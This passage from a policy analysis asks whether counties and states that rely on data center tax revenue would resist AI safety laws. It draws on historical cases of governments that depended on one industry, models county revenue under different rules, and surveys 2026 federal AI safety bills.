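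West Virginia's legislature, which votes on the state's AI laws, could eventually depend on data center tax revenue more directly than Virginia's does. It would receive most of that revenue itself, whereas in Virginia most of it goes to counties. The effect will stay small until large data centers are operating in West Virginia and paying tax, and legislators could still reduce the risk by saving the revenue instead of using it for permanent tax cuts.

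### Competing over the rules themselves

States have started to compete for data centers with lighter rules as well as tax breaks. In Colorado in 2026, one bill would have required data centers to match their hourly electricity use with renewable energy. Critics said the requirement would send data centers to Wyoming, which has no such rule, and a Democratic legislator proposed a bill offering tax breaks instead. Both bills had stalled by late April. Neither concerned the safety of AI models, but opponents of a state AI law could similarly argue that it would send business to a neighboring state without one. Virginia's governor gave similar economic reasons when he vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025.

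Tax breaks can also help states impose stricter rules. Michigan, Arizona, Washington and Illinois give them only to data centers that meet clean energy or efficiency requirements. A state could similarly require companies to follow a safety standard in return for a tax break, but those that didn't want to could give up the tax break or build somewhere else.

Montana went furthest in the other direction in 2025, when it passed the first right-to-compute law, Senate Bill 212. The law requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

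This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws that limit basic rights. A court hearing a challenge to a restriction would ask whether the government was protecting something important enough, whether it needed the restriction, and whether a narrower one would do. Courts usually require economic regulations to have only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

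The law would affect some AI safety rules more than others. A cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model clearly restricts the use of computers, so Montana would have to show that no narrower rule could prevent the harm. That would be difficult when the danger is uncertain and the cap is a precaution. A duty to publish safety plans might not count as a restriction on computing at all. The law also names some interests that justify government action, such as preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data center buildings, so neighbors could still get help with noise.

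Montana's law is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass an AI law that makes an exception to it. Federal law also overrides it. It probably constrains state agencies and local governments most, because they can't change it themselves.

The law's supporters argued that it would attract data centers and AI companies. Montana has no general sales tax to waive, so legal protection is one of the few other incentives it can offer. But the protection is valuable only to a company that expects Montana to restrict computing. The law also doesn't improve the supply of electricity, which is usually a company's first concern. If a large data center does come to Montana, that will be weak evidence that the law attracted it, unless the company turned down a similar site elsewhere with equally good power.

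The idea spread quickly to other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version of it, and legislators in Ohio introduced a similar bill in 2025. In New Hampshire, which also has no general sales tax, supporters proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. The amendment would need approval from three-fifths of each legislative chamber and two-thirds of the voters. It would be much harder to undo than Montana's statute because legislators could not repeal it with an ordinary bill.

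### How South Dakota won Citibank

South Dakota showed in 1980 that a small state can attract a large company by removing a rule. Inflation was high, and New York limited the interest that banks could charge on credit cards. New York-based Citibank was paying more to borrow money than it could charge many of its cardholders, and was losing heavily on credit cards.

In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate allowed in its home state. This meant Citibank could charge New York customers a higher rate if it moved its credit card business to a state without a limit on interest rates.

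South Dakota repealed its limits on interest rates in 1980, initially at the request of its own bankers, who had the same problem with inflation as Citibank. To move there, Citibank also needed a formal invitation from the state under federal banking law. Governor Bill Janklow supported the idea, and the legislature quickly passed the bill. Citibank moved its card operations to Sioux Falls and eventually employed about 3,000 people there. New York loosened its own limits later in 1980, and in 1981 Delaware removed its limits and lowered taxes on large banks to attract the same kind of business.

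South Dakota had about 0.3 percent of the American population, so nearly all of the cardholders who paid higher interest lived elsewhere, while the state got the jobs. Many of those cardholders may also have benefited, because banks that could charge more were willing to give cards to more people. But the state's legislators had little reason to consider cardholders elsewhere, and they could change the rules for them without weighing the costs and benefits for the country.

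Citibank could apply South Dakota's rule to customers in every state, but an AI developer can't currently do the same with a state's AI rules. A developer that moved its servers to Montana would still have to follow California's law on advanced models, because Montana can exempt it only from Montana's own rules. If Congress let developers follow their home state's law everywhere, a state that needed the revenue could attract them with weak safety rules, and people in the other 49 states would be affected too.

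## What single-industry towns and similar budgets show

Places that depended for years on one large employer or taxpayer are a better guide to how Loudoun County might behave than South Dakota is, because Loudoun already has its data centers, while South Dakota changed its law to attract a new bank. Evidence on the second premise, that dependent governments protect the source of their revenue, comes from steel towns, prison districts, towns with nuclear plants, the American states that receive payments from tobacco companies, and Ireland, which collects much of its tax from foreign technology firms.

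### Gary's late start on clean air

Gary and East Chicago, two neighboring steel cities in Indiana, had similarly dirty air in the mid-twentieth century. East Chicago passed a pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. In *The un-politics of air pollution*, Crenson (1971) traced the delay to the ownership of the mills. Several companies owned mills in East Chicago, while U.S. Steel had built Gary as a company town and still dominated its economy.

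Crenson found little evidence that U.S. Steel had fought the ordinance. Campaigners recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible but take no position. In his account, Gary's officials avoided the subject because they expected the company to object. If he is right, this was structural dependence, because the company didn't need to lobby. Using interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become a public issue where industry had a reputation for power.

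However, inaction is hard to attribute to one cause. Gary and East Chicago differed in more than who owned the mills, and Gary's residents may have preferred secure jobs to cleaner air. In Donora, Pennsylvania, the mills employed about 5,000 of the town's 13,000 residents. Even after smog killed about 20 people there in 1948, many residents would not blame the mills, according to In These Times' *Remembering the Deadly Donora Smog*.

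In *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, Greer (1974) found at least five reasons why Gary did nothing about its water pollution under Richard Hatcher, a reform mayor who took office in 1968. City officials feared that pressure might drive U.S. Steel away. Hatcher also lacked control of the Board of Health for three years and of the city council for his whole first term. His aides gave the problem low priority, residents weren't pressing for action, and officials knew little about what the mill was putting into the river. Hatcher later won a council majority and still did not act, so his early lack of power can't be the whole explanation.

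The same administration did take on U.S. Steel over air pollution. Greer calls that effort serious but only moderately successful, and a court upheld a strong order from the city's air pollution board. One difference from the water pollution was that the mill's smoke was worst in Gary itself. The mill's dirty water entered Lake Michigan west of the city and reached Chicago's water system three or four days later, while Gary drew its water from three miles offshore. As the economic models predict, the city was stricter about harm to its own residents than about harm to people elsewhere.

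State and federal authorities had no more success than the city in controlling the Gary mill's water pollution, although neither depended on the mill as the city did. Indiana's pollution board ordered U.S. Steel to stop the discharges in 1970 but lost in court after making errors, including failing to keep a transcript of its hearing. A federal prosecution ended in 1972 with a $5,000 fine for discharges on a single day. According to Greer, a representative of a major steel company had always sat on the state board, which suggests regulatory capture rather than local dependence as the cause.

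In 1969 Carl Weigand, the acting chief of air pollution control in a nearby part of the region, complained that a company could sometimes stop enforcement just by telling a councilman or city hall "we could move this operation", according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018). Weigand was describing obstacles to his own work, so he wasn't neutral, but he was well placed to see why cases stalled.

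### Lighter enforcement for big employers

A study of many towns can separate the effects of dependence from the peculiarities of one city. In *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, Deily and Gray (1989) examined 49 steel plants, which made up nearly all the capacity of the American companies that then ran large, traditional mills. Between 1976 and 1987, companies closed or sharply cut back 21 of the plants.

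Deily and Gray counted the inspections, notices of violation, penalties and other actions that air pollution agencies directed at each plant each year from 1977 to 1986. They estimated how the count varied with the plant's share of local employment and its predicted chance of closing, controlling for how much it polluted and how active its state's regulators were.

A plant with a 10 percent larger share of local employment faced about 2.2 percent fewer actions. By the same estimate, a plant with double the share would face about 14 percent fewer. Plants also faced 5 percent fewer actions for each 10-point increase in their chance of closing, but only where county unemployment was above about 7 percent.

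The agencies still responded to pollution. A plant that emitted 10 percent more faced about 2.1 percent more actions. But the estimates imply that if one plant polluted twice as much as another and also employed twice as large a share of its county, regulators would have taken about the same number of actions against both.

Officials had some reason to worry about closures. A 10 percent increase in the enforcement a plant could expect raised its chance of closing by 4.3 percentage points. In Lackawanna, New York, Bethlehem Steel decided to shut its plant, putting 7,300 people out of work. The company had paid $6 million in taxes, half of the city's budget, and the city began planning to lay off police officers and firefighters.

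Lackawanna lost jobs and tax revenue together, which is the main difficulty in applying Deily and Gray's study to data centers. They measured employment, not taxes, so their results can't show whether regulators would have spared a plant that paid half the city's budget but employed only 50 people.

Some of the results have other possible explanations. Regulators may have avoided plants that were likely to close for fear of bad publicity, or because they saw no point in making a company spend millions on equipment for such a plant. The second explanation can't account for why large employers faced fewer enforcement actions. Contrary to expectations, plants in counties with high unemployment generally faced more enforcement.

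It is also unclear whether the lighter enforcement made the air dirtier. Plants moved in and out of compliance as they broke agreements and negotiated new ones, and the model explained almost none of the variation in compliance. Deily and Gray (1991) published the study as a journal article under the same title. The article omits the compliance analysis but reports the same results for large employers and for plants likely to close.

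State agencies did much of this enforcement under federal supervision, so the study shows that a higher level of government may take a town's losses into account even when the town doesn't make the decision. Deily and Gray assumed that regulators were trying to reduce pollution at the lowest total cost to society, and that total includes the cost of a closed mill to its town. The leniency would therefore be a mistake only if regulators gave the town's losses too much weight.

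### Prison districts and sentencing laws

Prisons provide the closest test of whether local reliance changes votes on a wider rule. A sentencing law applies throughout a state, as a state AI law would, but the jobs that depend on it are in a few districts. Rural communities built hundreds of prisons in the 1980s and 1990s after losing work in farming, logging, mining and manufacturing. Political scientist Rebecca Thorpe writes in Good Authority's *Republicans and Democrats support sentencing reform* (2015) that these communities came to rely on prisons as they might on a new textile or auto parts factory.

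For *Perverse Politics* (2015), Thorpe recorded the location, size and capacity of prisons in California, New York and Washington State from 2000 to 2010. She then examined how state legislators voted on punishments for nonviolent offenses, comparing those with prisons in their districts to those without who belonged to the same party, had similar ideology scores and represented similarly rural districts.

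Legislators with prisons in their districts were more likely to support harsh sentences and oppose reform. The effect was clearest among Democrats, because most Republicans opposed reform regardless of their district. In *The Politics of Prisons*, Thorpe told Marema that New York Democrats' opposition to drug law reform rose from about 40 percent in a rural district with no prisons to about 90 percent in one with the most. These percentages are a statistical model's predictions for 2007 and 2008, with other factors held at their averages, not counts of actual votes. The 90 percent figure is for an extreme case, and most districts with a prison would fall below it.

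Thorpe found the weakest effect in Washington State, which has few prisons, and she found no effect in metropolitan districts in any state. She thinks urban areas are less vulnerable because they have more kinds of employers. If that is right, a wealthy suburban county such as Loudoun should face less pressure than a poor rural county whose first large taxpayer is a data center, even if Loudoun collects far more money.

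Rural voters tend to be more conservative about crime, which may explain part of these results. Thorpe acknowledged to Marema that it is very difficult to separate this completely from the effect of prisons. Her ideology scores help, but they may miss what voters in a particular district think about drugs. Her *How rural prison economies impede bipartisan efforts to end mass incarceration* (2015) describes another motive for legislators. The census counts prisoners as residents of the place that holds them, which gives shrinking rural areas more seats in the legislature and more state and federal money. A data center doesn't add anyone to the census, so part of the effect may have no equivalent in Loudoun.

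In 2010, New York decided to count prisoners at their home addresses when drawing state legislative districts. Votes after that change could help separate the two motives, at least by showing how much legislative seats mattered. If legislators from districts with prisons became more willing to shorten sentences, representation was probably a large part of why they had resisted.

Prisons may not even do much for the local economy. Prison Legal News' *Prisons Don't Fix Rural Poverty* describes a 2024 report by the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, that disputes the promise of economic revival. Thorpe also argues that legislators protect prisons whatever their actual effect on the community. If so, officials will protect an industry as long as they believe they depend on it. Loudoun's supervisors have firmer grounds for that belief, because they can look up the data center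 revenue in the county budget.

This resistance didn't stop sentencing reform. New York loosened its drug laws in 2009, just after the votes that Thorpe modeled. Between 2007 and 2018, 34 states passed sentencing and corrections reforms under one national program, many of them unanimously, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bipartisan Support for Justice Reinvestment Legislation* (2018). Legislators from prison districts could have weakened those bills before the final votes, and the vote totals wouldn't show it. But legislators from a few prison-dependent districts evidently couldn't block a law that most of the legislature wanted.

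### Towns with a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant affects a local budget much as a large data center does. In both cases, one company owns extremely valuable property, uses few public services and pays a large part of the taxes. A nuclear plant usually employs between several hundred and 1,500 people, which is more than a data center but far fewer than a steel mill that pays as much tax.

Maine Yankee, a nuclear plant in the small town of Wiscasset, Maine, paid more than 90 percent of the town's property taxes. Opponents forced three statewide votes on shutting it, in 1980, 1982 and 1987, and lost all of them. Wiscasset supported the plant and had depended on it for 25 years, but the owners closed it in 1997 because they no longer expected it to be worth the cost of repairs.

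The Vermont senate voted 26 to 4 in 2010 against letting the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant run beyond 2012, after it had leaked radioactive water. But officials in Vernon, the host town, wanted it to stay open because it was by far the largest taxpayer there. Federal courts stopped the state from closing the plant because they found that legislators had acted out of concern about radiation safety, which only the federal government may regulate. The owner, Entergy, closed the plant at the end of 2014 because it was losing money, and Vernon's voters abolished the town's police department that year.

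In 2017, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Entergy and an environmental group to close Indian Point, a nuclear plant about 25 miles north of New York City. Entergy, the plant's owner, was paying local governments around $32 million a year, including about a third of the Hendrick Hudson school district's budget. Officials in the host village of Buchanan objected, but they weren't part of the negotiations. Cuomo thought the danger to millions of people in and around the city outweighed the cost to a village of about 2,000. The plant shut in 2021.

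Host communities have sometimes been on the winning side. When Exelon announced that it would close its plant in Byron, Illinois, in 2021, local school officials went to the state capital to ask for help. In September 2021, the legislature approved up to $694 million in subsidies over five years for Byron and other plants. The town's influence is hard to judge because Exelon, the plant's unions and people worried about carbon emissions had all asked for the same thing. Local governments around the Diablo Canyon plant in California instead responded to a 2016 closure plan mainly by bargaining for compensation.

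The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows what can happen when a government that depends less on a plant's taxes has the power to block it. In 1983 Suffolk County's legislature decided that the surrounding area could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to take part in the emergency planning that the plant needed for a license. Shoreham never operated commercially. It had provided most of the tax revenue of one small school district, which had no power over evacuation plans. The county had more than a million residents and many other taxpayers.

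These cases support the second premise only for plant closures, the most extreme kind of rule. Closing a plant ends nearly all of the revenue at once, while requiring the owner to install a better pump costs the town nothing unless the owner closes the plant over it. The towns' resistance to closures is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have opposed ordinary safety rules. Tax revenue was also not their only reason to resist, since they wanted to keep the jobs, and people who had lived beside a plant for decades may have considered it safe. These towns are not a random sample either, because closure fights attract attention when the town objects.

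### States that needed the tobacco companies to survive

In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits that 46 states had brought over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sold cigarettes in the United States. This gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival.

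That interest became obvious in March 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. A company that loses a lawsuit usually has to post an appeal bond, a guarantee that the money will be there if its appeal fails. The judge set this one at $12 billion. Philip Morris said it might have to file for bankruptcy and miss a payment of about $2.6 billion that it owed the states in April.

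Attorneys general from more than 30 states asked for a smaller bond, in effect helping a company they had recently sued avoid the immediate consequences of losing a lawsuit brought by others. The judge reduced the bond to $6.8 billion, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005.

Legislatures gave the companies more permanent protection. Florida had already capped appeal bonds at $100 million per defendant in 2000, while a Miami jury was deciding a class action that ended in a $145 billion verdict. Most states have since passed their own limits. California's limit applies only to signatories of the 1998 settlement and their affiliates, so it is hard to explain as general court reform.

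The payments equaled only 1 or 2 percent of states' general fund spending. Even that small a share may be enough to influence officials who have already budgeted the money and could lose it within weeks. But states also had other reasons to pass the caps. Tobacco companies lobbied for them, other businesses wanted them too, and a defendant that can't afford its bond loses its right to appeal. Some states would probably have passed caps even without the settlement.

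States continued to regulate smoking in other ways. Between 2002 and 2008 they more than doubled the average state tax on a pack of cigarettes, and many banned smoking in restaurants and bars. Both policies reduce cigarette sales, which lowers the settlement payments. The higher taxes replaced some of that money, but the smoking bans raised no revenue. The states seem to have protected the companies from sudden ruin while accepting, and even speeding up, their slow decline.

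A government that relied on AI developers' spending could face a similar conflict if a law exposed those developers to enormous lawsuits. The tobacco case suggests that officials would try to limit how much a developer could lose at once. It gives less reason to expect them to oppose safety rules with modest, predictable costs.

### Ireland's taxes and Europe's privacy law

Ireland collected about €24 billion in corporation tax in 2023, roughly 27 percent of its tax revenue. Ten companies, most of them American technology and drug firms, paid more than half of the corporation tax. Foreign companies that came with the help of Ireland's investment agency employ more than a tenth of the country's workers, so Ireland could lose jobs as well as tax revenue if they left.

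Ireland is also the main enforcer of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, against many of these companies, because the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the investigation. For Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, that regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Regulators in other countries can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles disputes they can't resolve.

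The board has repeatedly made Ireland's decisions tougher:

- **WhatsApp, 2021:** Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The final fine was €225 million.
- **Facebook, January 2023:** Ireland proposed no more than €36 million and accepted the company's legal argument for using personal data to target advertising. The board rejected the argument, and the fine rose to €210 million.
- **Meta, May 2023:** Ireland proposed to stop the company from sending Europeans' data to the United States, but without a fine. The board required one, and it came to €1.2 billion.

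Ireland had a small financial reason to seek larger fines, because its treasury keeps them. A government thinking only about this year's revenue would have wanted the largest fine it could defend, but a government thinking about where companies will report their profits for the next 20 years might prefer a smaller one.

Ireland's government was openly willing to give up a great deal of revenue to defend a tax system that had attracted many other companies. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland went to court to argue that Apple didn't owe the money, and finally lost in 2024.

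Ireland's privacy record is weaker evidence because its Data Protection Commission is independent of the government that sets taxes. The commission may have proposed low fines because it feared losing in court or lacked staff. Its plan to stop Meta's data transfers could also have cost the company more than any fine. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other regulator objected to either draft decision. Luxembourg, another small country that has attracted American companies with its tax rules, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021.

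If dependence did make Ireland lenient, the board limited the damage by letting regulators from countries that collect little tax from Meta overrule the regulator in Ireland, which collects a lot. American states have no such board for their AI laws. A state that enforced its own law weakly would face pressure only from its own courts and voters, and from Congress.

### How data centers compare

The cases differ in what the governments stood to lose and in who made the decision.

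| Case | Jobs | Share of revenue | Who made or enforced the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary and U.S. Steel | The city's dominant employer | Crenson and Greer did not measure it | The city, with state and federal agencies for water | Air ordinance 13 years after East Chicago's; no effective action on water |
| Steel plants, 1977–1986 | Often thousands per plant | Half the city budget in Lackawanna; otherwise unknown | State and federal agencies | Fewer actions against large local employers |
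| Prison districts | Often a main local employer | Thorpe measured prisons, not revenue | State legislatures | More votes against reform, but New York passed it |
| Nuclear host towns | About 600 to 1,500 per plant | From a third of a school budget to over 90% of property tax | Federal government for safety; owners and states for closures | Towns opposed closing or sought compensation; most of the plants closed |
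| States with tobacco payments | Few in most states | 1–2% of general fund spending | State courts and legislatures | Most states capped appeal bonds, but also raised cigarette taxes |
| Ireland | Over a tenth of workers at foreign firms | About 27% of tax revenue | EU law, enforced first by Ireland | EU board raised several fines; later large fines met no objection |

Data centers supply about 40 percent of Loudoun's general fund, a share within the range for nuclear towns. But they employ far fewer people than steel mills, so a county that lost a data center would not immediately face 7,300 unemployed residents. Homeowners' tax bills would rise later, and the increase might anger more people, but each of them would have much less at stake than a steelworker who had lost a job.

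The best-designed studies concern the cases least like data centers. Deily and Gray's study and Thorpe's study each compared many places and controlled for other explanations, but they measured dependence through employment or the number of prisons. The nuclear, tobacco and Irish cases are closer to Loudoun's situation because large payments were at stake, but they are individual histories, and lobbying, jobs and honest disagreement about the rules could explain much of what happened. The evidence that governments protect jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they protect tax revenue alone.

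Wiscasset depended on one plant that a single decision could close, whereas Loudoun's data centers have many owners, so no single closure would ruin its budget. But because operators can install their next servers elsewhere, the county is more likely than a nuclear town to lose part of its revenue without anyone announcing a closure. A county in that position may react to rules that would hardly have worried Wiscasset, such as one that made operators delay a single round of purchases.

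The dependent governments also differed greatly in power. Buchanan could only object to a deal that others had made, and New York's prison districts were outvoted. But the states that received tobacco money could change their own laws on appeal bonds, and most did. A host county is in roughly Buchanan's position when its state considers an AI safety law. A state that collected a large part of its budget from data centers would be closer to the tobacco states.

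## Which AI safety rules would reduce local revenue

Few AI safety rules would cost a county with data centers nearly as much as closing a nuclear plant costs the town that hosts it. A rule reduces the county's revenue only if it makes the land, buildings and servers there less valuable or leads companies to buy fewer servers.

The table ranks the main kinds of rule from least to most costly for a county that already has many data centers. Most of these rules are not in force anywhere yet, so the ranking is based on how each would work rather than on measured losses.

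| Rule | County with many data centers | County expecting its first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Liability for harm | Small effect, except after a huge court judgment | A developer in trouble may cancel its site |
| Approval before release | A temporary dip in equipment tax | Possible delay |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Possibly a lasting fall in equipment tax | Fewer new sites |
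| National building moratorium | Growth slows, but most existing revenue continues | The expected revenue doesn't arrive |
| Limits on computing power | Anything from almost no effect to the loss of most equipment tax | Some sites may never open |

### What a halt in purchases would cost

Suppose operators in a county buy $1 billion of servers every year. The county charges $4.15 per $100 of assessed value and assesses each server at 50, 40, 30, 20 and then 10 percent of its cost over five years, as Loudoun did before 2026. At any time the county has servers of all five ages, so it taxes 150 percent of one year's purchases and collects $62.25 million a year.

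If operators buy no servers for a year, the newest group is missing from the tax base. The county then taxes 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100 percent of a normal year's purchases, and its revenue falls by a third, to $41.5 million. After a second year without purchases, it taxes only 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 percent, and revenue falls to $24.9 million, which is 60 percent below normal.

The loss continues after purchases restart, because the missing servers would have been taxed for five years. After a one-year halt, revenue would be 27 percent below normal the next year, then 20, 13 and 7 percent below in the following three years. The county would lose $62.25 million in all, equal to a full year of equipment tax.

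A delay would cost the county much less than a cancellation. If operators made up for the halt by buying $2 billion of servers the next year, the county would collect $4.15 million more than normal in each of the following five years. It would then recover the $20.75 million it lost during the halt, and a modest reserve fund could cover the temporary shortfall.

Past growth in purchases changes the result, because the newest servers then make up more of the tax base:

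| Growth in purchases before the halt | Below forecast, first year | Below forecast, second year | Below last normal year, first year | Below last normal year, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| 25% a year | 43% | 71% | 29% | 55% |
| 50% a year | 51% | 78% | 27% | 51% |

This forecast assumes growth would have continued. A fast-growing county would fall further short of its forecast than a slow-growing one, but its revenue would drop less from the previous year's level, because new servers lose a smaller fraction of their taxable value each year than old ones. A county that had already promised the added revenue to its schools would care more about the shortfall than about the drop.

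Growth of 50 percent is plausible, since Prince William County's revenue from data center computers would have risen by about 56 percent in 2025 even at an unchanged tax rate. If the county lost a third of that year's $218.1 million, or about $73 million, its total data center revenue would fall by about 16 percent, because the tax on buildings and land would continue. To replace the money, the county would need to add about 6 cents to its real estate tax rate, which would cost the owner of a $500,000 house about $290 a year.

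### Disclosure, audits and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has enacted a law with the same elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share them. CSIS describes an emerging consensus centered on published safety frameworks, so the most common approach to AI safety law is also the least likely to reduce county revenue.

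Such a law would reduce a county's revenue only if the developer paid for compliance out of its server budget and therefore bought fewer servers that the county would have taxed. Suppose compliance costs a developer $20 million a year, all of it from the server budget, and one county hosts a tenth of the developer's computing. The county would have $2 million less in new servers each year. It would lose $41,500 in the first year and $124,500 a year once the reduction had worked through the assessment schedule. The $20 million is hypothetical, but even ten times as much would cost the county only about $1.2 million a year.

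Fines wouldn't affect local revenue much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an early draft in Congress set a penalty of $1 million per violation. A developer that spends billions on computing could pay several such fines without canceling any computing orders.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further than the state laws. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would also assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

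The July bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, says the department would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order against one model would leave the servers in place, so the county would still tax them and the developer could use them for another model. The county would lose revenue only if the order lasted long enough to change what companies bought next.

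### Liability and approval before release

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their plan for a SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, which includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

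Liability costs a developer more when its models are more dangerous. If a developer spends $40 billion a year on computing and expects to pay an average of $200 million in damages, its costs rise by half a percent. That might lead it to buy slightly fewer servers or spend more on making its models safe.

A very large court judgment could do more damage, because it might bankrupt a developer. Even then, the servers would still exist, and their owner would still owe the tax. Developers often rent servers from a cloud company, which could rent them to another customer. The county would lose revenue if nobody else wanted the servers, or if their owner stopped replacing them.

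Requiring approval before release could affect server purchases more directly. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. His bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that couldn't sell its new model for several months might delay ordering the servers to run it.

If approvals delay every server order by three months, operators will buy only three-quarters as much as usual in the first year, and the county's equipment tax revenue will fall by about 8 percent. Purchases will then return to normal, and the loss will shrink over time because the servers they didn't buy would have lost taxable value as they aged. If purchases had been growing by 50 percent a year, however, the same delay would keep revenue about 10 percent below the forecast for as long as the growth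 continued.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because a developer can order servers while it waits and still needs machines to run its older models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so some of the delay may already exist. A refusal would be more serious than a delay, because a developer that expected the government to block its next model would have less reason to train it.

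### Limits on capabilities and computing power

The draft SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address how fast AI improves, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what goes into developing the models.

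Limits on capabilities and limits on computing power could have quite different effects on a county. If CAISI limited capabilities, companies would still need servers to offer their existing models to customers, and they might shift spending from training to those servers. A limit on the computing power used to develop models would reduce purchases of training servers unless companies found other uses for them.

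Suppose 40 percent of the servers that operators buy in a county are for training advanced models, and a limit cuts those purchases in half. Total server purchases would fall by 20 percent and stay at that lower level. The county's equipment tax revenue would fall by 7 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, and 20 percent by the fifth. The county would lose less at first than it would under a halt, but its revenue wouldn't recover.

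A real county would struggle to make this estimate because it rarely knows what the servers are used for. Pilz and Heim thought it infeasible to separate the AI part of the data center industry from the rest, since one building may host both AI and other computing. A county whose servers mostly handled video, banking and office software would lose little revenue even under a strict limit on AI training.

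In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies could presumably keep running existing models. But if they are buying servers partly in the hope of building superintelligence, a ban would give them less reason to buy.

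Some people in the AI industry support limits of this kind. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to the statement, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems help develop their successors. This is one of the most feared subjects in AI safety, but the bill would only require tracking, so it would cost a county about as little revenue as a disclosure law.

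The mildest laws also use computing power to decide which developers have to comply. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A data center with 16,000 H100s would take about six months to reach that threshold if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second in practice. The developer could then keep training, as long as it followed the rules on frameworks and reports.

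A true cap at 10²⁶ operations would limit each training run, but the data center could then train another model. A stricter rule could limit the number of chips in use. Operators couldn't add to their total but could replace old machines, so a county with steady purchases would keep roughly the revenue it had. A county would face losses like those from a purchasing halt only if the government barred companies from installing any new chips, which none of the three main bills in Congress would do directly.

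### A national building freeze

Sanders has also called for a national moratorium on new data centers until protections against AI's dangers are in place. The moratorium would be a facility rule with an AI safety purpose, and its effect on local revenue would be the easiest to see.

Places where data centers are expected but not yet built would lose the most revenue. In Stafford County, most of the revenue growth expected from the industry would come late or not at all.

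Loudoun and Prince William would keep their finished data centers, and operators could keep filling them with new machines. A shortage of space might help these counties, since companies that couldn't build elsewhere would have more reason to use all the space in existing buildings. But land waiting for data centers would lose value, and the tax on it would fall.

A national freeze would also weaken a developer's threat to build in another state, because no other state could accept new data centers. The developer could still build abroad if it found enough power there.

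### Moving the servers doesn't escape a model rule

The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. The definition doesn't depend on where the servers are, so a developer that moved them from Virginia to Texas would pay for the move and still have the same duties under the Act. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters gave a uniform federal rule as a reason for supporting the bill. Under a uniform rule, no state could offer developers lighter requirements.

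State model rules work in much the same way. If California tightened its law, a developer could stop offering its newest model to Californians, but it would lose a very large market.

A developer could more plausibly warn that the rule would make it buy fewer servers everywhere. Loudoun would then bear its share of the reduction, but no other county would gain what Loudoun lost. Local governments therefore have much less reason to undercut one another over model rules than over taxes. A county might still want the rule defeated, but it couldn't attract servers from its neighbors by opposing it.

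Taxes on electricity and water are easier to escape. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) warns that they may lead AI companies to "shop" for the cheapest jurisdiction, including places abroad. Virginia's legislature passed an electricity tax despite this risk. By this reasoning, that tax gives operators a better reason to leave the state than California's safety law does.

Some safety rules would fall between the two types. If a state required inspectors inside every data center that trained advanced models, a developer could avoid inspection by training elsewhere. The state would then face a credible threat that developers would leave, even though the rule was meant to make models safer.

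### What Congress had done by December 2026

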